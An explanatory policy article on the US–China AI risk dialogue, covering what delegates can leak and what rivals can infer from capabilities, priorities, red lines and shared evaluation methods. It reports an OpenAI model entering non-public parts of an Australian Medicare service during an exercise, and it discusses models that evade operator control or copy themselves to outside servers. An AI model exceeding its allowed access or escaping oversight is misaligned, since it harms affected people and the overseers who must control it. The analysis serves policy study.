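# What US–China talks on AI risk could reveal, and how to limit it

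## What are the US–China talks on AI risk, and what counts as a leak?

In the US–China talks on AI risk, officials from the two governments discuss the use of advanced artificial intelligence in cyberattacks and weapons, AI accidents, and AI systems that escape their operators' control. The talks began in Geneva in May 2024, lapsed after one meeting, and resumed in September 2026. American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the world's frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. A serious accident in either country, or an accident that the other side mistakes for an attack, could therefore hurt both.

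The two countries are also rivals, and many of a frontier model's capabilities are dual-use, meaning they can serve both civilian and military ends, or both beneficial and harmful ones. A model that finds software flaws for the owner to repair can find the same flaws for an intruder. An official who explains why such a model worries his government tells the other side something about it. Some critics fear the talks will give away more than they are worth, and whether they do depends a good deal on who takes part and what those people know.

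### From Geneva to the White House

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold such talks when they met in California in November 2023, and the delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Two technology policy specialists led the American side: Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council, the president's foreign-policy staff, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. Yang Tao, a career diplomat who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. He also brought officials from the science and industry ministries and from the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator. People often describe the meeting as American technical experts facing Chinese foreign-policy officials, which is roughly true of the leaders but less true of the other delegates.

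The mismatch probably arose because the two governments went for different reasons. American officials told reporters beforehand that they wanted to discuss the risks of advanced systems, that joint research on frontier models was off the table, and that they would not negotiate over export controls on technology. Beijing wanted to discuss those controls, and its account of the meeting recorded a stern complaint about them. A diplomat in charge of the whole relationship is the natural person to deliver such a complaint, and a safe one to send because he cannot reveal technical details he does not know. The White House said it had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. Neither government's account mentioned a particular model or test, and no second round took place before Biden left office in January 2025.

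The most concrete result of the Biden period came in Lima on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed the need to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. Both governments published the statement. Neither had to reveal a secret to make it, because a government can promise to keep a person in charge of a launch without describing its command system. Without that description, however, the other government has no means of checking the promise.

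AI returned to the leaders' agenda when President Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) says that the two presidents agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". Fudan University (2026), in a commentary published ten days after the visit, said the meeting had brought AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue. The specialists consulted by a Stanford University project for DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were less enthusiastic, and the forum's introduction referred to the "uncertain promise" of the newly announced channels. A more definite plan emerged on 21 July, when Reuters reported that an official AI dialogue was in preparation. By the eve of Xi's return visit, according to Asia Times (2026), the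 risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property were near the top of the summit agenda.

The first meeting was part of a trade negotiation. On Sunday 20 September, Vice Premier He Lifeng met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer in New York for economic consultations. Zhang's *China, US have candid, in-depth, constructive exchanges during consultations* (2026) mentions in a single sentence that they also discussed AI. China's commerce ministry later called this the two sides' first dialogue on AI under their economic and trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents. The two sides did not discuss export controls on chips, and Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reported the next day that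 Beijing had not yet answered.

Late on the last day of Xi's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), published the same day, still described the summit as having ended without a formal AI agreement. China's State Council confirmed the dialogue and the channel that Saturday. Each government issued its own text of a few sentences, and the repost *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two side by side. They match closely, except that the American text promises the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese text "in November 2026".

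They also give the technology different names. Official American papers now call AI "super intelligence", or SI, a term that Trump prefers. Researchers have long reserved that term for a hypothetical system far beyond human ability in almost every field, but the White House uses it for AI in general, so an "SI incident" could involve just a model already on the market. The White House said that both sides had agreed to adopt the term, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). But the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout, as does Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The American "SI Dialogue" and the Chinese "AI Dialogue" are the same forum.

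The governments had settled little beyond the two names. Berkowitz observed that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. A week after the announcement, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) still described the alert system as something Washington would propose. The American side also limited how far the talks might go. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Xi had been warmer, telling Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to China's account of the summit (reported in Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*).

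### Did the dialogue meet in November 2026?

Bessent gave the fullest public account of the agenda on 10 November, in prepared remarks to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue should help to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also quotes him as expecting the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. This list came from the American side, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that China's public summary named none of these areas of work. It added that, as of 17 November, the governments had announced no separate date for the dialogue.

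Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. In public, Trump cautioned that rules might slow innovation, whereas Xi wanted people to stay in control of AI (Euronews, 2026, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. He said both that humans should always take part in "any military decisions" and that no "major military operation" should start without a human being involved (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The second version leaves much more room for autonomous weapons, and no agreed wording exists to decide between them. The agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks (Voice of America, 2026, *US, China leaders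 agree on human control of military SI...*). As of 28 November, neither side had explained how it would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

It is less clear whether the dialogue itself met in November. Bessent had promised that the Shenzhen meeting would advance it, and the summary at the head of The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) went further, referring to a new Shenzhen dialogue. On that reading, the presidents' conversation was the November exchange. But a conversation between presidents is poorly suited to comparing testing methods, and no working-level session is publicly known to have taken place that month, in Shenzhen or elsewhere. Neither government has said that any testing method, model or incident report was shared. As of early December 2026, the known content of the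 exchange is a principle about human control, which Bessent described on television and China's account put more generally. The presidents are due to meet next in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

So there has been little opportunity for anything technical to leak through the new talks. Most of the risk lies in the program Bessent announced, which, as far as outsiders know, the two governments have not begun to carry out.

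### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats sort such talks into tracks. Track I talks are between governments, such as those in Geneva, New York and Shenzhen. Track 1.5 talks include both officials and private experts, with the officials usually attending in a personal capacity. Track II talks include only private experts. A well-known example is the dialogue on AI and national security that the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since 2019.

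Track I and track II talks risk leaking different things. An official in track I speaks for his government, so the other side can infer a good deal from his choice of words. A professor in track II does not speak for her government, so listeners will give less weight to what she says about its intentions. But if she also advises an AI company, she may know far more about how its models work than anyone in the official delegation. A government that watches only its diplomats could therefore miss leaks of technical information.

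### Four things that people call a leak

A leak is information that one government did not mean to share but that the other learns through the talks. This definition is narrower than the ordinary meaning of "leak", which covers almost anything a rival comes to know. Suppose, for example, that an American delegate tells his Chinese counterparts that his government tests new models for their ability to break into computer networks.

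If a US official's superiors approved a statement he makes in the talks, it is a deliberate disclosure and not a leak, though it may be unwise and may benefit the Chinese side. Governments often disclose things on purpose to reassure or to warn, and a dialogue would have no point if nobody did.

A Chinese official then asks how hard the tests are. The American replies that his colleagues had to replace the old set in the spring because the newest model solved every problem in it. He meant to talk about testing, but if the Chinese side knows roughly what the old set contained, it now has a lower limit for American offensive ability. This is unintended capabilities disclosure, a leak about how advanced a country's offensive or dual-use AI is. Such a leak doesn't directly make the listener's own AI more capable.

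Proliferation is the spread of know-how that helps others build more capable offensive or dual-use AI. It would occur if the American went on to explain which tools and instructions his colleagues had given the model to make it succeed, because Chinese engineers could try the same with theirs. Some leaks cause proliferation, but know-how can also proliferate without a leak if a government shares it on purpose, perhaps because it thinks a safety technique is worth sharing. The distinction matters for policy because a rival who learns how to build a strong model keeps that ability however he reacts to the disclosure. Learning only how strong a model is may make him more cautious or more alarmed, and the disclosing government might even welcome the result.

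The remaining case is espionage that uses the talks for access and introductions. An intelligence officer might travel with the delegation as an adviser, copy a phone left in a hotel room, or note which American expert seems unhappy at work and might answer a friendly message next year. This can happen even if nobody says anything careless during the talks. What the officer copies from the phone is a leak under the definition, because it got out through the talks. A break-in at an American company's servers the same week is not a leak, because it would have happened without the talks. An expert who meets a Chinese colleague at a conference dinner and gives away a secret two years later falls between these cases, because it is hard to say how much the dinner contributed.

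People who argue about the talks often confuse these four. A warning that China will "learn about American AI" could refer to any of them, and the remedies differ. For example, better drafting helps with careless answers but not with a compromised phone in a hotel room.

### Who holds the secrets

The definition assumes that the information belongs to a government. That was a fair assumption for nuclear weapons, because states built them and kept the designs, but it is only partly true for AI. Companies train the frontier models in both countries, and they know sooner and better than anyone else how capable an unreleased model is and where it fails. The US government has needed the companies' consent to examine these models. According to *US to evaluate upcoming models*, developers submitted new models for government testing voluntarily as of May 2026, although officials were considering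 an order to make it compulsory.

Governments also depend on companies for information about incidents. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise, and most of what the public knows about the event comes from OpenAI. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the Australian government learned of it only in September. If officials warned Beijing about such an event, they would largely be passing on information that a company had gathered.

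China's government wants more control over what its companies know. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that two ministries have proposed adding 23 AI-related technologies to the country's export-control catalogue. The ministries cited the risk that AI might escape control or spread improperly, and said that normal international exchange could continue. Beijing also worries about proliferation, then, and Chinese delegates will have information to protect.

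Delegates cannot leak what no company has told them, and Treasury and trade officials probably know little about the inside of any model. But a serious exchange on testing would need people with that knowledge, from the companies or from the government offices that test their models. Revealing their secrets would also count as a leak if the government that sends or briefs them did not mean to release those secrets. The companies are already targets. A White House memo by Kratsios, described in Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026), accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American firms. The memo was written before the Beijing summit, months before the new dialogue existed.

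## What can a rival infer from stated capabilities, priorities, worries and red lines?

A delegate who reveals none of the secrets in his briefing papers may still inform the other side, because his listeners will wonder why he said what he did. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) describes how this could happen in talks about AI. Guest and Williams wrote it for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, in the month of the first Geneva meeting. It concerns unofficial dialogues, but most of its reasoning applies to official ones too.

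They argue that participants in talks can disclose their country's AI capabilities against their government's wishes in two ways. A participant may do it deliberately, perhaps because he thinks candor will build trust. Or he may do it by accident, since it is hard to discuss, say, which research a country is funding without revealing something about what it can do. A government can reduce deliberate disclosure by choosing and instructing its delegates carefully. Accidental disclosure is harder to prevent, because the delegate may not notice it.

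### From a remark to a conclusion

Suppose Chinese delegates discussing which AI risks governments should regulate keep returning to pathogens designed with AI. An American listener knows that they could have raised many other dangers, that people tend to dwell on what they have evidence for, and that these delegates may have heard about models no outsider has seen. She may conclude that an unreleased Chinese model has become better at designing pathogens. Guest and Williams use this example and a similar one in which participants talk mainly about AI-enabled cyberattacks. In both cases, they say the listeners may be right or wrong.

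Rivals can also draw inferences from new precautions. If a delegate mentions that a company has begun red teaming its models for some danger (paying people to try to make the models do the dangerous thing), listeners may take this as evidence that the models could plausibly do it. If they learn that the company has tightened many precautions at once, they may conclude that it believes its newest model is much riskier than the last.

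How much a rival learns from the talks depends on what it could have found out anyway. If a company has announced a safeguard on its website, a rival can already read about it. But some precautions are hard to see from outside, such as tighter security around a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), so a remark in the talks could be the only sign of a change. Sharing technical detail also risks proliferation, because explaining how a company checks its models for misuse might reveal how it built them.

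### How far should one remark move an estimate?

What a rival can infer depends on how a delegation with nothing to hide would have behaved. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that the other country has a dangerous unreleased model. She believes that its delegation would raise the topic 80% of the time if the country had such a model, and 30% of the time if it didn't, because the danger is widely known.

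Of 100 such rivals, 20 would have the model, and 16 of those would raise the topic. Of the 80 without it, 24 would raise the topic anyway. So 16 of the 40 delegations that raise it would come from a country with the model. The remark therefore doubles the observer's estimate from 20% to 40%, but she should still think the model probably doesn't exist.

Silence is informative too. Sixty of the 100 delegations don't raise the topic, and only four of those have the model, so the observer's estimate falls to about 7%. A delegation can hide whether it has the model by keeping quiet only if delegations without the model are equally likely to keep quiet. If delegations with and without the model always raise the topic, hearing it raised leaves the estimate at 20%.

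News coverage weakens the inference in much the same way. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos model, released in April 2026, had unprecedented cyberattack capabilities and heightened official concern in both countries. After that, almost any delegation might bring up AI hacking. If 60% of those without a secret model did so, the remark would raise the estimated chance that a delegation has one only from 20% to 25%.

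| Situation | Raise the topic if they have the model | Raise it if they don't | Estimate after the topic comes up | Estimate after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 80% | 30% | 40% | 7% |
| The danger is in the news | 80% | 60% | 25% | 11% |
| Everyone always raises it | 100% | 100% | 20% | No silence to interpret |

Several remarks together can strengthen an inference. If the same delegation also mentions a new safeguard, and that remark is just as telling and has an independent cause, the estimate rises from 40% to 64%. But delegates usually speak from one set of instructions. If both remarks come from the same briefing paragraph, the second adds very little, and an observer who counts it as fresh evidence will become too confident.

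The percentages are invented, and a real analyst would have to guess at them. Guest and Williams do not measure how often such inferences are right. The arithmetic is useful mainly because it makes the analyst consider how often a country without the dangerous model would have said the same thing, which people tend to forget.

### Assessments of capability

In early December 2026 outsiders had a real precaution to interpret. On Wednesday 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American government communications and intercepts foreign ones, warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. It gave no details, but urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Two days earlier Anthropic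 had published a theoretical attack on that newer encryption, and at first it was unclear whether the warning was related. On Thursday Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that it was not, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026).

An analyst in Beijing could combine these statements. The government learned of the discovery from an AI company. If newer encryption is the remedy, the weakness presumably lies in the older kind. Whitehouse called the discovery new and valid and said he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it, so an attack probably takes the resources of a state. His clarification calmed the public, but it also narrowed the possibilities for the analyst. She would still not know which algorithms were affected or whether the attack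 needed a quantum computer, because Whitehouse declined to say. She would also go well beyond the evidence if she concluded that American AI could now read China's secrets. Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no sign that AI had cracked modern encryption.

Both governments chose to disclose this because they had to say something to get network operators to act. A delegate who explained the same precaution in private would invite the same deductions, and listeners could ask follow-up questions. They might also draw several competing conclusions. When the NSA called for a move to post-quantum cryptography in August 2015, the statement's odd wording and timing set off so much speculation that Koblitz and Menezes (2015) wrote a paper, *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma*, weighing the competing theories.

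A delegate who discusses the other side's models may reveal his sources. Suppose an American official warns his Chinese counterparts that an unreleased model at a Shanghai company can get around its operators' controls. If the warning is accurate, the Chinese side will want to find out how he knows. Perhaps only nine of the 40 people who have seen the test results had seen them by the date of the meeting. If the American also repeats a figure from an early draft that the company later corrected, the suspects are the three people who received that draft. The United States may then lose its access to the company, and a human source may be imprisoned. Chinese counterintelligence could also set a trap by sending slightly different versions of a report to different offices and waiting to hear which one the Americans repeat.

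An assessment of a model that anyone can download carries no such risk, because any competent laboratory could have done the same assessment. Officials can therefore discuss these models fairly freely. But a warning would often be most valuable when it concerned a model that a company was keeping secret.

An official may also think a pass rate or a date is harmless when an engineer on the other side would find it revealing. Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends that the US government work closely with frontier developers to keep the talks from inadvertently revealing intellectual property or national security information. The developers would recognize a revealing detail sooner than a Treasury official would. But they also have commercial reasons to call many things sensitive, and Carnegie Endowment adds that officials should be aware of the companies' own interests.

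### Research priorities

A delegation's statements about research spending are harder to interpret, because a government may fund a field in which it leads or one in which it has fallen behind. If Chinese officials say they have doubled the budget for AI that defends computer networks, the Americans might infer either that Chinese networks are becoming harder to attack or that a recent attack on them did serious damage. The remark is more useful if the Americans also know something else, such as which laboratory got the money.

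Even correct information about a strength can help a rival. Guest and Williams imagine a country whose superiority in AI-enabled cyber defense becomes well known. Its rivals might then invest in more sophisticated attacks, or plan to compete in ways that do not involve computer networks. Either way, they save the money they would have spent attacking the country where it is strongest.

A rival can also infer priorities from the choice of agenda. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Bessent said on CNBC that the talks should develop best practices to make sure that "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", as Semafor reported. This remark gives a Chinese official little evidence that Washington thinks a terrorist group could already do serious damage with an existing model. Keeping weapons from terrorists is about the least controversial goal that two rivals can announce,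 so a government would probably choose it whatever its models could do. Both kinds of government in the example above would therefore say it about equally often.

Beijing's complaint in Geneva in 2024 about American export controls is weak evidence that the controls were hurting China, since Beijing would have had reason to protest even if Chinese companies were coping well. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that people on the American side complained privately that the discussion had not seriously engaged with frontier risks. This lack of engagement does not show that China had no worrying models, because the diplomats Beijing sent may not have known of any.

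### Worries and disagreements

A country's stated worries can be more useful to a rival than its stated capabilities, because they may reveal where to attack. Guest and Williams point out that if a country admitted that the AI systems running part of its critical infrastructure were not robust, its rivals would know to target those systems.

The risk is practical, because hackers whom the United States links to the Chinese state have already been inside American infrastructure. In the Volt Typhoon campaign, they entered energy, water, transportation and other systems, and in 2023 they stayed in part of the electric grid for 300 days, according to SecurityWeek's *China Admitted to Volt Typhoon Cyberattacks on US Critical Infrastructure*. Hackers with that kind of access would gain little from hearing that AI in power stations can be unreliable, which any engineer could have told them. They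 could do much more with the information that a certain control system stops responding when two sensors disagree. A delegate can usually describe the problem without giving the harmful detail.

Americans hope to learn about Chinese weaknesses in the same way. Jeannette Chu, the senior export-control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, argued in July 2026 that dialogue helps Washington see China's successes and failures in AI. She said that a country that shuts itself out loses the ability to understand the other's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it" (reported by Chow). Chinese officials can read her remarks too, and some will presumably expect the Americans to use the talks to look for weaknesses.

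Delegates may also reveal that their own side is divided. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says that in Washington no institution is clearly responsible for evaluating models or deciding on their release. An executive order of June 2026 began to create a classified process for evaluating models' cyber capabilities, but the process is voluntary and several agencies are competing to lead it. On the Chinese side, the internet regulator, several ministries, the security services and the army all have a stake, and none has clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier models.

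A rival already knows this much from published work, but in the talks it may learn who disagrees about what. Suppose an American delegate remarks that the Commerce Department would accept a 48-hour deadline for reporting incidents but the intelligence agencies would not. The Chinese side then knows it can wait for Commerce to win the argument, or offer something that would help Commerce win. It also knows that a promise from Commerce alone may not hold. If the delegate adds that two AI companies object to government testing, a Chinese intelligence officer learns which firms might have unhappy employees worth approaching.

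Disagreements between agencies can also reveal how strong the evidence of a model's danger is. If one agency considers the model dangerous and another does not, the evidence is probably mixed. A rival who learns this may give less weight to the delegation leader's claim that the model is a grave threat.

Letting some of these divisions show could be useful. If the Chinese delegates think the American government is united, they may mistake one agency's aggressive statement for settled policy, or see bad faith in a broken promise that resulted from a dispute between departments. Asia Society argues that cooperation will need institutions on both sides with enough authority to sustain an agreement, and each government has to know whether the other has them.

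### Three meanings of "red line"

People at these talks use "red line" to mean conduct that both sides would ban, a threshold that would trigger a response, or the limit of what a negotiator may concede. An American who says an AI attack on hospitals is "a red line for us" might be proposing a ban or threatening to retaliate, and his listeners would draw different conclusions from each.

**A shared ban** reveals little. Guest and Williams list red lines for AI development among their lower-risk topics, and experts from both countries have already published some. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons amounts to such a ban, and it revealed no secrets.

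The risk grows when the two sides work out the details, because a negotiator who wants to ban something usually has to explain what should remain legal, and the exceptions he requests suggest what his government plans to do. Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University, wants China and the United States to agree on mutually acceptable red lines for AI and nuclear weapons, and to develop more detailed frameworks for assessing and controlling the risks. He considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. As a scholar, he can say this without revealing much. If a general said it during official talks, the other side might infer that his country already had AI in those systems or planned to install it. If he then asked for an exception for early-warning software, he would reveal roughly where it was.

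Stating a response threshold encourages a rival to act just below it. Suppose the United States tells China that it would retaliate if an AI system broke into the controls of an American power station. A Chinese planner may infer that the station's billing computers are a safer target. He may also infer that the Americans can detect and trace a break-in at the controls, because otherwise the threat would be empty.

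Military history has many examples of this practice. In salami tactics, a state takes what it wants in slices, each too small to justify a war. *Salami Tactics* (2021) lists five conditions that make this attractive: retaliation would be costly, the victim is unlikely to reverse the gain, each slice is easy to take, the aggressor can calm fears that it will take more, and there is more to take. A standard example is North Korea, which has tried to wear down the alliance between the United States and South Korea with small attacks. An essay in War on the Rocks describes these attacks as calibrated to minimize the chance of crossing the allies' red lines. The research organization RAND describes how Russia, China and Iran have also exploited and stretched American thresholds for a major war.

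Some strategists therefore prefer to be vague. Nonfiction's *The past and future of nuclear deterrence* presents the argument that vagueness helps nuclear deterrence because an adversary who doesn't know where the line is can't calculate what he would gain by approaching it. On this view, a delegate who describes his government's real threshold weakens it, even if he means to sound firm.

The opposite case is that an unstated threshold cannot deter, because a rival cannot avoid a line it doesn't know about. Western strategic theory holds that a threat should specify both the prohibited act and the consequence, according to Georgia Tech's account of research on Russian red lines. The Strategist's *The West needs to draw the line on Russian, Chinese grey-zone provocations* argues that Western governments have failed to define a threshold for low-level provocations, and that Russia and China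 exploit this almost daily. Not knowing a rival's thresholds may also be dangerous at the start of a crisis. Beardsley and Wilkenfeld (2024), who studied the opening moves of international crises, found some indication that the early stages are the most volatile.

American policy on cyberattacks partly supports each argument. The United States has said that it is ready to use force if a cyberattack amounts to an armed attack, and Vish (2026), in *Cyber Redlines and China*, judges that this has largely deterred states from the most damaging kinds of attack. She thinks deterrence has failed below that level, and her main example is Volt Typhoon. She proposes that Washington set a clearer and lower line by announcing that it will no longer tolerate Chinese access to systems where that access has no value for espionage and could only serve to harm civilians. The intruders' presence would be enough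 to cross the line, without proof that they meant harm.

She also insists that the United States carry out its threats. In 2021 Biden warned Russia that he would act if it kept sheltering ransomware gangs, who lock victims' computers and demand payment. By early 2022 Washington was using its leverage with Russia on the Ukraine crisis instead. The attacks had resurged by 2023, so clear wording had not been enough. NSI's (2018) slides on deterring small land grabs likewise call a clear declaratory policy "no panacea".

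Most of this evidence concerns territory, nuclear weapons and ordinary hacking, so it bears on AI only by analogy. Still, it suggests a rough rule. A government loses little by stating a threshold if it could tolerate everything just below it. Otherwise, it should set the threshold lower, as Vish proposes, rather than rely on vagueness for protection. It should keep secret any gap between the declared threshold and the real one. For example, an American delegate who let slip that Washington would probably overlook a one-hour blackout would reveal how much damage China could do without provoking a response.

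The two sides must also define which events warrant an alert through the incident channel. EconoTimes noted in November that the public statements leave out who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert. Once the governments agree on a definition, each will know which kinds of incident the other need not report. That seems acceptable, because without a definition either side could keep quiet about almost anything.

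**A bargaining limit** is the worst deal a government would accept, and a rival that knows it can hold out for that deal. Suppose the two governments are negotiating how quickly each must report a serious incident. The Americans ask for 24 hours but have instructions to accept anything up to 72. The Chinese want as long as possible but could accept 24. If neither side knows the other's limit, they might settle near 48. If the Chinese learn that the Americans would accept 72, they have no reason to agree to a shorter deadline. The United States would then lose a day's warning of every future incident, even though the leak revealed nothing about AI. Rivals have learned such limits before, through intercepted messages in 1921 and a newspaper leak in 1971.

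Such a limit is worth protecting during the bargaining, but keeping it secret has almost no value afterward. Secrecy can also hurt both sides. If the Chinese had opened by demanding a week and the Americans an hour, each might have gone home believing that no deal was possible when there was plenty of room for one. A mediator or a well-timed private hint might have saved the deal.

People outside government sometimes suggest concessions in public. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, has written that the talks should aim for agreements that constrain China's development of AI and place "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities". A Chinese reader might wonder whether serving officials would accept the same, but McGuire cannot commit them, and his remark is much weaker evidence than a delegate's slip would be. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent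 AI risks* quotes him and disagrees, arguing that he treats the dialogue as an arms-control negotiation. If Brookings is right and the talks remain an exchange of information, delegates will have fewer bargaining limits to protect, but they will still have some. The September discussion took place inside a trade negotiation, so a careless remark about AI could also have revealed to the Chinese side how much Washington would give up on tariffs.

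### Mistakes and deception

Delegates may misunderstand one another even in the same room. In December 2024, Chinese and American officials discussed cyberattacks in Geneva, separately from the AI talks held there that May. According to The Wall Street Journal, a Chinese official's remarks about the Volt Typhoon hacking campaign were "indirect and somewhat ambiguous" (quoted in Schneier (2025), *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon*). Most of the American delegation took them as a tacit admission that China was behind the campaign and as a warning about Taiwan, which implies that some of the Americans heard them differently. People who weren't at the meeting have to rely on the newspaper's unnamed sources.

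If the majority was right, the official's admission was probably a deliberate threat. Dakota Cary, a China specialist at the security company SentinelOne, told the Journal that a Chinese official would acknowledge the intrusions only on instructions from the top of Xi's government, as WLS-AM's *China admits conducting cyberattacks against US* (2025) reported. In that case, the Americans learned what Beijing wanted them to believe about its intentions, whether or not it was true.

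Governments also bluff about their red lines. Vladimir Putin declared the Ukrainian region of Kherson part of Russia in 2022 and backed the claim with nuclear threats. Six weeks later Ukrainian forces liberated the city of Kherson, and Russia did not carry out the threats. The Russia analyst Nigel Gould-Davies argues that Russia has no red lines, only a changing set of options whose risks and benefits it continually weighs. If he is right, the red line a delegate reports to his capital may not exist.

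A government might exaggerate its AI capabilities to win concessions or respect, or play down a strong model to avoid alarming its rivals. Live discussion suits both purposes because nobody can check a claim on the spot. Guest and Williams mention the possibility that participants will allude to secret projects with supposedly impressive capabilities. Bluffing can achieve only so much, as the arithmetic in the earlier example shows. If countries without a dangerous model raise the topic as often as countries with one, and observers know this, raising it no longer changes anyone's estimate of whether a country has such a model. But then a truthful warning won't change that estimate either, which matters because both governments say the talks should help them warn each other.

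It is hard to predict whether states will overestimate or underestimate their rivals. Guest and Williams suspect that overestimates are more common, because security agencies tend to assume the worst, but they also give examples of underestimates. ChatGPT seems to have surprised many governments, and people sometimes describe AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that defeated leading players of the board game Go, as a shock to China comparable to Sputnik. An accurate disclosure would correct either kind of mistake, but its effects on the race between the two countries are harder to predict. Guest and Williams suggest debriefing participants after a dialogue to help them notice any skewed impressions of the other side. If an official comes home convinced that China has a secret model, the debriefers could ask exactly what he heard, and how likely he would have been to hear it even if China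 had no such model.

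## How much does sharing an evaluation method give away?

The remarks discussed so far were mostly asides, but in an exchange about testing, explaining the method would be the purpose of the meeting. The people best able to explain it would also have the most information to protect. The two governments seem more likely to take up testing than any other technical subject, though nearly all the evidence for this comes from one American official.

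Bessent put testing models before release on the agenda he set out in New York in November, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times. *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026), which covered the same speech for China's state news agency, Xinhua, mentions his plans for the dialogue but not testing. Xinhua's bulletin on the September agreement, *Urgent* (2026), gives the dialogue's purpose as an exchange of views on risks and benefits. That phrase is broad enough to include testing but does not guarantee it.

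In remarks that AsiaOne reported after the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said attackers were already using. He did not mention again his proposal to compare testing methods with China, a country whose models he regards as a threat. The risk of comparing methods depends on which parts of a test the Americans describe.

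### The parts of an evaluation

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. To find out whether a model would help a biology graduate make a dangerous pathogen, testers might recruit two groups of graduates, give one group the model and the other only a search engine, and ask specialists to grade each group's plans. Researchers call this a human uplift study. Like most evaluations, it has five parts, and a rival could learn something different from each.

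| Part | In the biology example | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Whom the testers worry about, and what they fear those people could do | Which dangers the government takes seriously |
| Tasks | The planning problems the graduates work on | Which steps specialists consider difficult |
| Elicitation | The instructions, tools and extra training that bring out the model's full ability | How to get more out of its own models |
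| Scoring | How specialists grade the plans, and which grade would cause alarm | How to measure its own progress, and when the government might act |
| Result | How much better the group with the model did | How capable the model is |

"Elicitation" here means drawing ability out of a model, not drawing information out of a person, as it does in intelligence work. The best-known example is the instruction to "think step by step". *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) points out that this phrase greatly improved how language models performed on many tasks, and that some developers have built it into the standing instructions of their reasoning models. Testers use such techniques to find out how dangerous a model could become, but anyone else can use them to make a model more useful.

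A rival learns more from several parts of an evaluation together than from each alone. For example, a low score may mean that the model is weak or that the testers did not try very hard to draw out its abilities. A rival cannot tell which from the score alone, but can make a good guess if it also knows how the testers elicited those abilities.

### Tests of attack and tests of escape

Guest and Williams think rivals can share more about testing whether a model could escape human oversight than about testing whether it could help with an attack. A model that can copy itself to a server its developer doesn't control has what they call an evasive ability, while knowing how to build a biological weapon is an offensive one.

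Their argument depends on elicitation, which means drawing out the worst a model could do. Testers often do this by deliberately making the model more dangerous, with special prompts or fine-tuning (further training for a narrow purpose). A team that explains how it got a model to attack networks well is therefore also telling a rival how to build a better attacker. Guest and Williams find it harder to imagine a rival using a model's ability to evade all human oversight as a weapon, presumably because the rival could not control such a model either. A rival who tests well for this ability is also less likely to cause an accident that harms everyone.

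Guest and Williams mention another reason for keeping offensive tests secret. A government that can't measure how good its models are at attacking will find it harder to plan attacks with them. The drawback is that it may also fail to notice that a model is dangerous. They allow that sharing even offensive tests might serve national security if a rival seemed likely enough to cause an accident and unlikely enough to attack. They do not estimate how often this would be true.

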